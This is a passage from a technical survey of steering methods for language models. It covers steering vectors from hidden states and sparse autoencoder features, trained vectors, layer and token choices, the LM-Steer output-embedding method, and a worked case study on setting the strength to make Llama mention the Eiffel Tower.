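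Where one reads the hidden state may matter more than the number of examples. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied only the source of the states and added the vector the same way each time. They tested whether steering could make three models mention everyday things such as dogs or coffee, adopt a style, refuse requests or give nonsensical answers. An answer counted as a success if it showed the target behavior and remained readable.

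| Text the model reads | State recorded | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | Last token | 47.6 |
| Instruction and question | Average over tokens | 33.3 |
| Instruction, question and answer | Last token | 24.8 |
| Instruction, question and answer | Average over tokens | 42.6 |
| Answer only | Last token | 21.6 |
| Answer only | Average over tokens | 19.8 |

The answers were the worst source of steering vectors, even though they are full of the attribute. Ye and colleagues explain that the state just before an answer prepares the coming words, whereas a state at the end of the answer mostly records words already written. Their best source supports this explanation. They used a prompt with an instruction, three complete examples and an unfinished sentence, such as "Before bed, I like to settle down with my", and took the state just before the next word, "dog". They then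 subtracted the state that the unfinished sentence produces without the instruction and examples, to remove what the sentence contributes by itself.

By the same logic, someone who wants a vector for the Eiffel Tower should record the state after "In Paris we climbed the" instead of averaging over an article about the Tower. The percentages are the best scores Ye and colleagues found for each source when they searched over layers and strengths. These results don't rule out other reading positions. Panickssery and colleagues read the state at an answer letter, after the choice, and their vectors worked. A letter may be a special case because the model could still go on to explain its choice.

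### Taking a vector from a sparse autoencoder

All these methods start from an attribute and look for its direction. A sparse autoencoder starts from the model and produces thousands of directions at once, before anyone has said what they want. It is a small network with two parts. For a hidden state h,

z = σ(hW_enc + b_enc)  and  ĥ = zW_dec + b_dec

In a sparse autoencoder, the encoder turns the hidden state into a long list z of feature activations, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. The decoder rebuilds the state from the few that remain. The autoencoder is trained to copy the state accurately while using few features. Each feature has its own row w_f in the decoder matrix W_dec, and that row can serve as a steering vector. Developers have published feature dictionaries for some models, such as Gemma Scope for Google's Gemma 2, so a user may only have to look up a feature.

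One can add αw_f to the hidden state as with any other vector. The alternative is clamping, which Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use. The program encodes the state, sets the chosen feature to a fixed value α, decodes, and then adds back whatever the autoencoder failed to copy the first time. Everything except the chosen feature cancels, which leaves

h′ = h + (α − z_f)w_f

Clamping is therefore also addition, but with a strength that depends on the token. With α at 100, a token where the feature is inactive gets the full 100, while a token where it is already at 80 gets only 20 more. This avoids adding the full amount to words that already express the attribute. Simple addition, however, works with any vector and doesn't require running the autoencoder during generation.

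Knowing what a feature does is the harder problem. Language models generated most of the published labels from texts that activate each feature, and Wu and colleagues note that these labels tend to describe particular words instead of broader ideas. In AxBench, features chosen by such labels steered output less well than a difference-of-means vector.

Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the tags that people put on their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature matches "baseball" if it is active in most posts with that tag and in few others. They kept the 50 best matches among features that measurably affected the model's output. These features came close to LoRA, an efficient form of fine-tuning, although prompting still did better. The result is fair evidence that the features themselves are useful, but it helps less with finding a feature for a particular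 topic. Someone who wants that topic needs a feature for it even if it isn't among the 50 best matches, and the dictionary may not contain one.

Results from AxBench show why it is important to check a steering vector's effect on output. A linear probe, which classifies a hidden state by its dot product with a learned direction, was among the best methods tested for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. Choosing the autoencoder feature that best detected a concept did not improve steering.

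### Training a vector for the job

To change the output, one can train the vector directly on sample responses that show the attribute. The training uses the same language-modeling loss as Yu and colleagues, but instead of a network, it adjusts a single vector w that is added to the hidden states.

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with AxBench, trains a single vector w both to detect a concept and to steer toward it. During training, the steering strength is the average of the k largest values of ReLU(h·w) in the text, where h is a token's hidden state and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A penalty pushes the remaining values toward zero so that w responds only to tokens where the concept appears. After training, the program adds αw to the hidden states, where α sets the steering strength.

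The detection part may not contribute much to steering. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) trained a similar vector without it and got nearly the same AxBench score for the smaller Gemma 2 model, 0.504 against 0.509 out of 2. But the simplest trained vector in the original AxBench tests hardly worked, so details such as how one scales the vector seem to matter a good deal.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, suspect that the language-modeling loss is itself a weakness, because developers train chat models partly on preferences between answers. Their method, RePS, uses pairs of responses to the same instruction, an ordinary response y and one with the concept, y_c. With the vector added, training raises

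Δ⁺ = β log p(y_c) / |y_c| − log p(y) / |y|

where |y| is the number of tokens in y. The weight β is larger when the unsteered model finds the steered response unlikely. An earlier preference method had tried to keep the steered model close to the original, which is a handicap if the aim is to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming.

RePS also trains the same vector to suppress the concept. In that case the program removes the part of the hidden state that points along w:

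h′ = h − [ReLU(h·w) / ‖w‖²] w

With the toy vector (2, −1), the state (4, 1) has a dot product of 7 and becomes (1.2, 2.4), which has no component along the vector. The state (1, 3) already points away from the vector, so it stays the same. Training also draws a new positive strength at random for each example, so that the vector works over a range of strengths. Wu and colleagues say this made training much more stable.

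Every new attribute still requires its own examples and training. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a hypernetwork, a network whose output serves as the parameters of another. The hypernetwork starts as a copy of the model with its later layers removed. It reads a description such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax" and produces a steering vector. Sun and colleagues trained it on about 16,000 descriptions, with 72 prompts for each.

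On descriptions that were not in its training data, the best version of the network scored higher than ReFT-r1 vectors trained specifically on those concepts. This version also takes the hidden states from the user's prompt as input, so it makes a different vector for every prompt. A simpler version uses only the description and makes one reusable vector for it. On new descriptions, the simpler version did worse than ReFT-r1 on the smaller Gemma 2 model and about as well on the larger one. All the descriptions came from labels of autoencoder features, so it is unclear how well the network would handle other kinds of requests, such as a company's style guide.

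Training a steering vector seems worthwhile when there are enough examples. Yang and colleagues found that, for the same side effects, learned methods tended to produce more of the attribute than methods that only compute a direction. When Heyman and Vandeputte steered Llama models toward personality traits at a single layer, vectors trained on sample responses did better than differences of means, and vectors trained to reproduce the effect of a prompt did better still in most comparisons. A difference of means is still the quickest way to find out whether an attribute can be steered at all.

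### Choosing the layer

The usual advice is to add the vector at a middle layer. Subramani and colleagues could recover sentences perfectly at layers 6 and 7 of the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, but not at the input embeddings or just before the output. They suspect that the input embeddings hold only basic information about words, and that too little computation remains after the last layer. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of Llama 2 and found the largest effects around layer 13 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter model and layers 14 and 15 of 40 in the 13-billion-parameter model.

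They also plotted the recorded states to see why. In the early layers, the states separated only by answer letter, A or B. States for the behavior and its opposite began to separate about a third of the way through the model, sometimes abruptly. For refusal in the smaller model, the separation was visible at layer 10 but not at layer 9. Plotting the states is a useful check before steering, because if a layer does not separate the states for the two kinds of text, it is unlikely to give a good vector.

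The advice to steer at a middle layer is only a rough guide. Turner and colleagues repeat it, but their wedding vector worked best at layer 6 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. AxBench tested two layers in each model, and both the difference of means and ReFT-r1 did better at the earlier one. A topic that shows up in particular nouns may form in earlier layers than a disposition such as sycophancy, although nobody has tested that explanation directly. Trying several layers on a few dozen prompts takes little compute and is safer than copying a layer number from another model.

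One can also steer at every layer. When Heyman and Vandeputte gave each layer its own constant vector, the score for personality traits in the smallest Llama rose from 57 to 96 out of 100, at strengths that kept the text as coherent as with prompting. They trained the vectors together, so that training could adjust each one for the effects of those in earlier layers. Vectors computed separately would lack this adjustment, and even the trained constant vectors tended to steer the model too strongly.

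### Choosing the tokens and the strength at each one

Panickssery and colleagues add the same vector at the same strength to every token after the prompt. This is simple and keeps the attribute present throughout a long answer, but it also disturbs tokens in the middle of a calculation or a quotation.

A much shorter intervention may be enough. Zhu and Zhu steered only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next four. In one example, the prompt asked for instructions to make a synthetic opioid, and steering its last token led the model to begin with "Sorry" and continue with a refusal. The first word becomes part of the text that the model continues, so the effect can last without further steering.

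Across four models and five tasks, these short interventions often kept much of the control gained by steering every token, while doing less damage to the model's accuracy on other questions. Steering five tokens generally gave stronger control than steering one but reduced accuracy more. In two of the tasks, steering at the start changed the format of the final answer to a math problem, even though the model wrote out its reasoning first.

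A higher strength can partly make up for steering fewer tokens. If the vector has strength λ on a set of tokens, Zhu and Zhu show that the closest match from steering only token j is roughly

β = λ × (total attention to the steered tokens) / (attention to token j)

If five tokens receive equal attention, adding the vector to all of them at a strength of 0.1 corresponds to adding it to one of them at 0.5. But the formula only matches the output of one attention head, so the strength that gives the best text may be different.

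Gated methods steer throughout the answer but vary the strength by token. To learn how the strength should vary, Heyman and Vandeputte measured the effect of a written instruction on each token. They had a model write an answer with an instruction in its prompt, such as one to be sycophantic, then ran the model on the same answer without the instruction. The difference between the two runs' hidden states at each token gave the instruction's effect, which was strong at some tokens and close to zero at others.

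Their method, called Prompt Steering Replacement or PSR, imitates this pattern with a small gate:

h′ = h + α ReLU(h·u + b) v

Here u and b are learned parameters that determine the steering strength from the hidden state. Suppose u is (1, 0), b is −2, v is the toy vector (2, −1) and α is 0.5. For the state (1, 2), the gate gives ReLU(1 − 2) = 0, so the state stays the same. For (4, 1), the gate gives 2, and the state moves to (6, 0). One form of training adjusts the gate and the vector until the steered states match the states the instruction produced, using only answers where the instruction worked and the text stayed coherent.

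The gate helped a lot when steering was applied at one layer, raising three models' scores on the personality traits from 57, 50 and 49 to 67, 75 and 61. When steering was applied at every layer, the gated and constant versions performed about equally well. Later layers seem to correct some of the unevenness, so a gate is most useful when only one layer is steered. Steering the user's question as well as the response made little difference.

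The same researchers' tests on formatting instructions offer some evidence on clamping. When they steered a single layer of the model Phi-3, a constant trained vector led to correct formatting 12 percent of the time. An earlier method that clamps every token to a fixed level along the vector reached 29 percent, and a gated vector reached 63 percent. These figures aren't directly comparable because the methods built their vectors differently and the constant one ran at a preset strength. Still, they fit the finding that written instructions do not bring every token to the same level.

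For a positive tone, the evidence favors trying a short intervention first, since sentiment was one of the tasks Zhu and Zhu tested. They did not test topics or named entities, which may have to appear well after the first sentence. A vector applied only at the start could lose its effect by then or force a mention too early. For these, the evidence better supports steering throughout the answer, preferably with a gate if only one layer is available.

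## Transforming the output word embeddings

A steering vector usually acts at a middle layer, and later layers turn the change into words. LM-Steer acts after the last layer, changing the output word embeddings that turn the final hidden state into logits. Han and colleagues posted the method in 2023 and published the final version at a 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

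### One matrix for each attribute

LM-Steer replaces every output embedding e with e + εWe. The usual softmax formula, P(v) = exp(c·e_v) / Σᵤ exp(c·e_u), where c is the final hidden state, then becomes

P(v) = exp(c·e_v + ε c·We_v) / Σᵤ exp(c·e_u + ε c·We_u)

W is a square matrix learned once for each attribute, and ε is the steering strength. A positive ε steers the output toward the attribute, a negative ε steers it toward the opposite, and an ε of zero restores the original model.

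In a toy example with invented numbers, the vocabulary has two words, "good" with the embedding (1, 0) and "bad" with (0, 1), and the final hidden state is (1, 1). Both logits are 1, so each word has a probability of 50 percent. Let W be diag(1, −1), which keeps a vector's first number and reverses the sign of its second, and let ε be 0.5. The embedding of "good" becomes (1.5, 0) and that of "bad" becomes (0, 0.5). The logits are now 1.5 and 0.5, and the probability of "good" rises to 73 percent. With ε at −0.5, it falls to 27 percent.

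The matrix acts only on a word's embedding, so words with similar embeddings get similar changes. A matrix trained on reviews that contain "wonderful" can make "superb" more likely too, even if "superb" never appeared in them.

To learn W, Han and colleagues fix ε at 0.001. They then adjust W so that the model with +εW predicts positive texts well and the model with −εW predicts negative texts well:

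L = −Σ log P₊(positive text) − Σ log P₋(negative text)

The value 0.001 is arbitrary, since a larger W would make up for a smaller ε. A second matrix, added with the same sign for both kinds of text, captures how the labeled collection as a whole differs from ordinary text, much as the collection embedding does in Attribute Alignment.

Training W takes little compute because W is applied after the model's last layer. W doesn't change the hidden states for a training text, so the loss doesn't have to be backpropagated through the layers. In GPT-2 large, each embedding has 1,280 numbers, so W has 1,280 × 1,280, or about 1.6 million, which is 0.2 percent of the number of parameters in the model.

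### The same change made to the hidden state

Moving the matrix to the other side of the dot product gives

c·(e + εWe) = (c + εWᵀc)·e

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. Transforming every output embedding is therefore the same as transforming the final hidden state once. In the toy case W and Wᵀ are identical, so the state (1, 1) becomes (1.5, 0.5). Its dot products with the original embeddings are 1.5 and 0.5, as before.

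Han and colleagues' program uses this second form. It is faster, and it avoids editing the embedding table. Many models use the same table for input and output, so editing it would also change how they represent their input. *EasySteer* (2025), which describes a steering toolkit, likewise lists LM-Steer as a change to the last layer's hidden state, h + εWh. This formula omits the transpose, which is harmless if it is omitted in both training and generation.

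This looks like adding a steering vector, but the amount added depends on the hidden state. Take the state (0.2, 1), where the context already favors "bad":

| Change | Chance of "good" at (1, 1) | Chance of "good" at (0.2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 31% |
| LM-Steer with ε = 0.5 | 73% | 45% |
| Adding the fixed vector (0.5, −0.5) | 73% | 55% |

The fixed vector adds 1 to the log odds of "good" against "bad" in every context, whereas LM-Steer adds half the sum of the state's two numbers, which is 1 in the first context and 0.6 in the second. When the state is (−1, −1), LM-Steer subtracts 1, and the chance of "good" drops from 50 to 27 percent. This reversal can be useful because a cheerful reviewer is more likely to write "bad" than "good" after "The service was never".

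A fixed vector w added at this point can't do that. It always adds the same amount, w·e_v, to the logit of token v, so it works as a permanent list of bonuses and penalties. Han and colleagues call this a soft blacklist and use it as a comparison.

### How far the theory goes

Han and colleagues derive LM-Steer from a hidden Markov model, a simplified model of text in which an unseen state changes from word to word and each state makes some words more likely than others. They describe each state by two sets of numbers, one for meaning and one for a condition such as tone. Two texts that start with the same meaning but different tones then differ by a matrix applied at the start. Han and colleagues prove that this matrix can be moved past each later step, without changing the result, until it applies to the output embeddings. Changing the tone at the start is therefore equivalent to making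 a linear change in the embeddings.

The proof treats the dot product as the word's probability, with no softmax, and requires the numbers that describe the states to be independent in a strict sense. A numerical search found hidden Markov models that meet these requirements, but this doesn't show whether English resembles one of them.

A further proof shows that LM-Steer can turn any distribution over texts of limited length into any other. The proof assumes that the context vectors and embeddings can be chosen freely, with a separate dimension for every possible sequence of words. A real model's embeddings are already fixed and have far fewer dimensions, so the case for LM-Steer rests on its experiments.

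### Results on toxicity and sentiment

Han and colleagues used GPT-2 models for the main tests. To reduce toxic language, they trained W on online comments labeled for toxicity. The models then continued 10,000 harmless prompts 25 times each, for up to 20 tokens. Perspective, Google's toxicity-scoring service, rated each continuation from 0 to 1. The toxicity figure below is the highest of each prompt's 25 scores, averaged over all prompts.

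The training data for sentiment were the movie reviews that Yu and colleagues had used. The negative prompts were ones that GPT-2 always continued negatively without steering. DExperts, one of the comparison methods, uses two extra models, one trained on the wanted kind of text and one on the unwanted kind, and adds the difference between their logits to the main model's logits.

| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity | Positive after neutral prompts (%) | Positive after negative prompts (%) | Perplexity |
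|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 0.527 | 25.5 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 29.3 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 60.0 | 86.0 | 26.8 | 58.4 |
| DExperts, large | 0.314 | 32.4 | 94.5 | 36.4 | 45.8 |
| Soft blacklist, large | 0.270 | 18.3 | 86.4 | 25.6 | 99.5 |
| LM-Steer, small | 0.296 | 36.9 | 90.5 | 57.3 | 54.4 |
| LM-Steer, large | 0.249 | 28.3 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 41.2 |

LM-Steer did well for such a small addition, and it took only 1.24 times as long as the unsteered model to generate text, compared with 2.94 times for GeDi and 270 times for PPLM. It was weaker at steering toward negative sentiment. On prompts that GPT-2 nearly always continued positively, LM-Steer with the large model reduced the share of positive continuations to 54.8 percent, while DExperts reduced it to 36.0 percent.

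The most informative comparison is with the soft blacklist, which came close to LM-Steer on toxicity and produced more fluent text. Most of the benefit there therefore seems to come from penalizing the same words everywhere. The blacklist did much worse on sentiment, where its text was positive less often than LM-Steer's with the same large model and had about 2.4 times the perplexity. This fits the toy case, since context affects whether a word sounds positive more than it affects whether a word is an insult.

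Four students also compared 50 outputs from each pair of methods. They judged LM-Steer's text less toxic than unsteered GPT-2's 24.5 percent of the time and more toxic 19 percent of the time, and called the rest ties. Han and colleagues call the difference significant, but if every student rated every pair, the split was 49 judgments to 38, which could easily be chance.

They also tested whether LM-Steer could counteract prompts. When GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, followed ten instructions to write in an admiring tone, 94 percent of its text was positive. Steering toward negative sentiment lowered this only to 82.8 percent, so the prompts mostly outweighed the steering.

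Two matrices can be combined as ε₁W₁ + ε₂W₂, although sentiment and toxicity affected each other when Han and colleagues did this. To transfer a matrix W to another model, the program uses 4,000 shared words to learn a map H from the new model's embeddings to the old one's, then replaces W with HᵀWH. A matrix transferred from GPT-2 large reduced the small model's toxicity to about 0.31, but the map is imprecise, and the matrix had to be applied at a tenth of the usual strength to keep the text stable.

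### Which words carry a style

Because W acts on word embeddings, it is possible to find the words it affects most. Han and colleagues used a singular value decomposition to split the toxicity matrix into directions, ranked by how strongly the matrix magnifies them. For each leading direction, they listed the 20 words whose embeddings pointed most strongly one way and the 20 whose embeddings pointed most strongly the other way. They kept whichever group Perspective rated more toxic.

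The first directions were easy to interpret, with words such as "stupid", "idiot" and "garbage". Later ones were harder to interpret. One contained "winds" and "shadows", and another mixed "destructive" with "disabled", "gun" and "Republicans". Using Perspective to pick the group may make the lists look more toxic than the directions are. But if the mixed list is accurate, a matrix meant to remove insults could also make a model less likely to mention disabled people or a political party.

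W can also mark the words in a finished text that show a style. The program computes log P_steered − log P_original for each token and finds the run of up to five tokens with the largest total. In the first toy case, "good" scores 0.38 and "bad" scores −0.62.

### What a change at the last step can do for topics and entities

Unlike a vector added at a middle layer, a change after the last layer doesn't alter the stored keys and values that later tokens attend to. Later tokens can attend to the word the model outputs, but not to the change that made it output that word.

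Changing one word can still have a large effect. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained fixed vectors to improve a Qwen model's answers to math problems. A vector at the last layer alone closed more than half of the performance gap between the original model and full training. It mainly raised the probability of "To" as the first word of the answer, and adding "To" there by hand produced about three quarters of the vector's gain. A vector one layer earlier did better, mostly because the last feed-forward step could process it.

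For a business topic, then, the last step can raise the probability of "investors" and "market" wherever they are plausible, and each topic word chosen makes others more likely. Braun, Mucsányi and Bahrainian (2025), in *Logit Reweighting for Topic-Focused Summarization*, tested a direct version of this on news summaries. They added a constant to the logits of 25 words associated with a topic and variants of those words. The summaries used more of the topic's vocabulary, but when the constant exceeded 10 they consisted almost entirely of topic words. Boosting only words that already had a reasonable probability avoided the problem. The paper's topic scores depend on mostly the same words that were boosted, so they can't show whether a summary is really about the topic.

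Steering toward a named entity is harder. LM-Steer could raise the probability of "Eiffel" after "In Paris we climbed the", and the model would then continue from that word as usual. But the matrix only re-ranks candidates for the next token, so it doesn't make earlier sentences lead up to the mention. It would also tend to raise the probability of tokens with similar embeddings. Han and colleagues report no test on named entities, and they say the method suits conditions related to wording.

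Some indirect evidence suggests that steering a model toward an entity takes more than the entity's word embedding. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) compares a hidden-state vector for a target word with the difference between two input embeddings. The embedding difference often produced the target word, but in confused text, and it failed altogether for "airport". In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), vectors that switch a model from one software tool to another overlapped only slightly with the output embeddings of the tools' names. In chat-trained models, the cosine similarity was 0.12 to 0.24 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones).

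### Later tests and successors

Other researchers' tests of LM-Steer have been less favorable. *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (2025) confirms that LM-Steer controls sentiment strongly, with an average positive score of 0.95 from one classifier. But its text had a perplexity of 72 and a score of 0.56 from a grammar classifier, compared with 12 and 0.86 for the paper's new method.

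Radevski and colleagues tested LM-Steer on Qwen3-8B with two requirements at once, such as a language and a word count. It met both 18.1 percent of the time, compared with 90.7 percent for written instructions, and the quality of its successful answers averaged 1.3 out of 5. They note that LM-Steer suits soft preferences like sentiment and is a poor fit for such strict requirements. A difference-of-means vector met both requirements only 1.6 percent of the time, so acting at the last step wasn't the only problem.

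*Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, a successor by An, Park and colleagues (2026), uses token scores instead of a learned matrix. Each score measures how much more often a token appears in text with the desired attribute, such as politeness, than in other text, with less weight given to differences based on few occurrences. At each step, the method adds a constant to the logits of the highest-scoring tokens among the model's most likely candidates. The scores are fixed, but the candidates change with the context, which keeps implausible words out. With Llama 3.1 8B, this method matched the requested reading level 84.5 percent of the time and the requested politeness 77.2 percent of the time, compared with 37.1 and 56.7 percent for prompting. The model had not been trained to follow instructions, so prompting did worse than it would in a chat model.

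Other work has returned to steering the middle of the network. *From Black Box to Controller* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) amplifies groups of sparse autoencoder features at layer 6 of the smallest GPT-2. It reports positive text after 98.4 percent of negative prompts, at a perplexity of 34. LM-Steer's published figures for the same size of model are 57.3 percent and 54. The paper also reports a toxicity of 0.069, but that text had a perplexity of 11.6, less than half the unsteered model's, which makes it doubtful that the old and new figures come from the same test conditions.

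Their comparison between layers is more convincing because only the layer and the number of features changed. Layers 6 to 8 gave the best balance of sentiment and text quality, while layers 9 to 11, the last three, had limited effect. No equally direct comparison exists for LM-Steer on current models, and Yang and colleagues did not include it among the 23 methods they tested.

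## Setting the strength: a model made to mention the Eiffel Tower

In May 2024 Anthropic let the public talk to Golden Gate Claude, a version of its Claude 3 Sonnet model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. When users asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When they asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic produced this behavior by turning up one sparse autoencoder feature, without adding an instruction to the prompt or fine-tuning the model. It took the demonstration offline after 24 hours.

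The demonstration showed that steering can make a model mention a named entity, but not how hard it is to find a strength that works. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025) repeated the experiment with an open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, and a feature for the Eiffel Tower. It includes the failures, so it is a good case to follow from start to finish.

### What to measure the strength against

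Anthropic's demonstration was based on *Scaling Monosemanticity*, for which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of about 34 million features on hidden states from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures, and weakly to similar bridges and other landmarks. When they clamped this feature at 10 times the highest value they had seen in ordinary text, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

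They suspect such extreme values are necessary because a real passage about the bridge activates several related features at once, while steering raises only one. At around 100 times the maximum, the model usually repeated a single token forever.

Louapre used a published dictionary of 131,072 features for layer 15 of Llama's 32. Only one, number 21576, was clearly about the Eiffel Tower. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such dictionaries, lists it as active on 0.007 percent of tokens. Its activation is highest, at 4.77, on "el", the last of the three tokens that spell "Eiffel".

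Anthropic usually steers at 5 to 10 times a feature's maximum activation, which would be roughly 25 to 50 for this feature. But almost any strength above 20 made Llama produce gibberish. Louapre could not explain the difference. One likely reason is that a feature's maximum depends on the dictionary and on how its developers scaled the hidden states, so "10 times the maximum" may be a much bigger change in one model than in another.

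A better way to judge the strength is to compare it with the size of the hidden state. A vector's size, or norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, so (3, 4) has a size of 5. Louapre ran the opening lines of *Moby Dick* through Llama and found that the typical size of a hidden state was roughly equal to the layer number, or about 15 at layer 15. The steering vector has a size of 1, so a strength of 7.5 at that layer adds a vector about half as large as the hidden state. If the added vector is at right angles to the hidden state, a strength of 7.5 turns the state by about 27 degrees, and a strength of 15 turns it by about 45 degrees.

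Without this comparison, a steering strength means little outside the model it came from. For example, Jørgensen and Hansen searched strengths between 100 and 575 for their features in Gemma 2.

### Three scores and their harmonic mean

To compare strengths, Louapre borrowed the scoring system that Wu and colleagues used in AxBench. A second language model, called the judge, reads each answer and gives it three scores of 0, 1 or 2. The first is for whether the concept is present, the second for whether the answer responds to the instruction, and the third for fluency. The harmonic mean combines them:

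H = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any score is 0, H is 0. Some examples show how this differs from an ordinary average:

| Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.0 |

The last row is a good answer from an unsteered model, with no mention of the Tower. Its ordinary average of 1.33 is higher than any that Louapre's basic steering achieved, so choosing the strength by ordinary average would lead to no steering at all. The harmonic mean avoids this because an answer needs at least a passable score on all three measures to do well.

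Louapre found the judge rather literal, since it sometimes gave no credit for mentions of Paris or of a large metal structure. It is also expensive to run, at three calls per answer, so Louapre tried some cheaper measures alongside it.

The most useful measure was repetition, the share of three-word sequences in an answer that repeat an earlier one. "E E E E E E" contains four such sequences, and the last three repeat the first, so it scores 0.75. In short answers, a score above 0.2 tended to be a real problem. Repetition had a correlation of −0.9 with both the fluency score and the instruction score, so it is a good warning sign that the text is breaking down. Its correlation with the concept score was 0, so it can't show whether the Tower appears. Searching for the word "eiffel" is a crude way to check that, and its correlation with the judge's concept score was 0.45.

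### The sweep

Louapre then tried strengths from 0 to about 14 on 50 prompts from Alpaca Eval, a public collection of about 800 everyday instructions. The results fell into three ranges:

| Strength | Share of typical hidden-state size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Under a third | Answers much like the unsteered model's, with no mention of the Tower |
| 5 to 10 | One third to two thirds | The Tower appears, while fluency and instruction scores fall abruptly |
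| Above 10 | Over two thirds | Mentions decline and the text turns into "E E E E E" |

Most of the change happened between strengths of 7 and 9, around half the typical hidden-state size. Even the best strength, 8.5, did not work very well. Its harmonic mean was about 0.45, with scores of around 0.75 for concept, 1.5 for instruction and 1.0 for fluency.

Other experiments have found a similar curve. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that personality traits became more visible at low strengths, peaked at low to moderate ones and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. The collapse can also be sudden. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes a test that steered three features together. At a strength of 500, words from the target group appeared in 88.9 percent of answers to unrelated prompts, and none of the text was degenerate. At 1,000,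 the next strength tested, the words appeared in 2.8 percent of answers and all the text was degenerate. Steps that large could easily miss the useful range.

The same paper shows why half the hidden-state size is only a starting point. Steering one feature at −1,000 and steering all three at −500 changed the size and direction of the hidden states almost equally, but produced different outputs.

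### Why more steering eventually means less Eiffel Tower

It may seem odd that a stronger push toward the Eiffel Tower leads to fewer mentions of it. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, offer an explanation based on a simplified model, where a difference-of-means vector acts directly on the state that produces the logits. In this model, steering at strength α gives a token z the probability

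P(z) ∝ p(z) × exp(αM(z))

Here p(z) is the token's unsteered probability, and M(z) measures how much more likely the token is in the positive example texts than in the negative ones. As α increases, a token gains probability only while its M is above the average M of the tokens the model is currently likely to pick. That average also rises with α, so it eventually exceeds the M of most tokens.

Suppose the next token can only be "the", "Paris" or "Tower", with M values of 0, 1 and 2. With invented starting probabilities, the formula gives:

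| Strength α | "the" | "Paris" | "Tower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 74% | 20% | 6% |
| 3 | 13% | 27% | 60% |
| 5 | 0% | 6% | 94% |

As the strength increases, the probability of "Paris" rises at first and then falls, even though the word is related to the Tower. At a strength of 5, the model would choose "Tower" almost every time, even where the sentence needs "the". The useful strengths are lower, where related words have become likely but the model can still choose ordinary words.

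The simplified model assumes that each context is about a single concept, which is rarely true of real text. Still, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same rise and fall for most of the tokens they tracked in eleven language models. They also prove that as the strength grows without limit, a real transformer's logits come to depend only on the steering vector, not the prompt.

Louapre's model seems to have broken down well before that limit. According to Neuronpedia, the tokens that the Eiffel Tower feature favors most when applied directly to the output include "lump", "stalk" and "Vintage", but the model kept writing "E". The later layers were apparently still turning the feature into the start of "Eiffel".

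The theory also predicts how much steering damages the model's ability to predict ordinary text. At strengths near zero, the damage grows with the square of the strength, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples the damage. Taimeskhanov and colleagues confirmed this pattern on a million tokens of web text. At large strengths the damage levels off, because the output no longer depends on the input and can't get much worse.

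### One strength, two prompts

The useful range also moves from prompt to prompt. Louapre showed this with two questions:

| Prompt | Strength 8 | Strength 11 |
|---|---|---|
| "Who are you?" | The model claims to be a large metal structure | Repetitive gibberish |
| "Give me some ideas for starting a business" | No obvious effect, perhaps a hint of French food and culture | A clear mention of the Eiffel Tower |

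No strength in this comparison works for both prompts. The theory predicts this variation, because the strength at which a token's probability peaks depends on how likely the prompt already made that token and its competitors. The model may be more likely to mention a tower when answering a question about identity than when answering a request for business ideas, which calls for a familiar kind of list.

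One remedy is to adjust the strength during generation. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) does this for text that moves between calm and storm. It first tests 224 combinations of steering settings, with strengths from 5 to 50 percent of the typical hidden-state size. High strengths at middle layers gave the most control but made the text less coherent. The method keeps eight combinations of different intensity and chooses among them at each step. Even these eight produced noticeably less coherent text than Joseph Conrad's *Typhoon*, with an average coherence score of 3.5 compared with 4.91 for passages from the book. Moving from calm to storm was easier than moving back, which suggests that a strength that works in one direction may be too weak in the other.

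### The test on 400 prompts

Louapre split the Alpaca Eval instructions at random into two halves of about 400 each, one for tuning and one for the final evaluation. The larger test compared steering at a strength of 8.5 with an unsteered Llama given a system prompt to refer to the Eiffel Tower in every response.

The steered model averaged 1.03 for concept, 1.35 for instruction and 0.78 for fluency. Its average harmonic mean was 0.44, compared with 1.67 for the prompted model. The prompted model was also much more fluent, at 1.55, although Louapre thought it often mentioned the Tower as if ticking a box. This fits the AxBench finding that prompting beats steering, but steering can also beat prompting. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model toward seven types of question, and steering scored higher than a written instruction on five.

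The 0.44 looks too low for the three averages. If every answer had scored exactly 1.03, 1.35 and 0.78, the harmonic mean would be

3 / (1/1.03 + 1/1.35 + 1/0.78) ≈ 1.0

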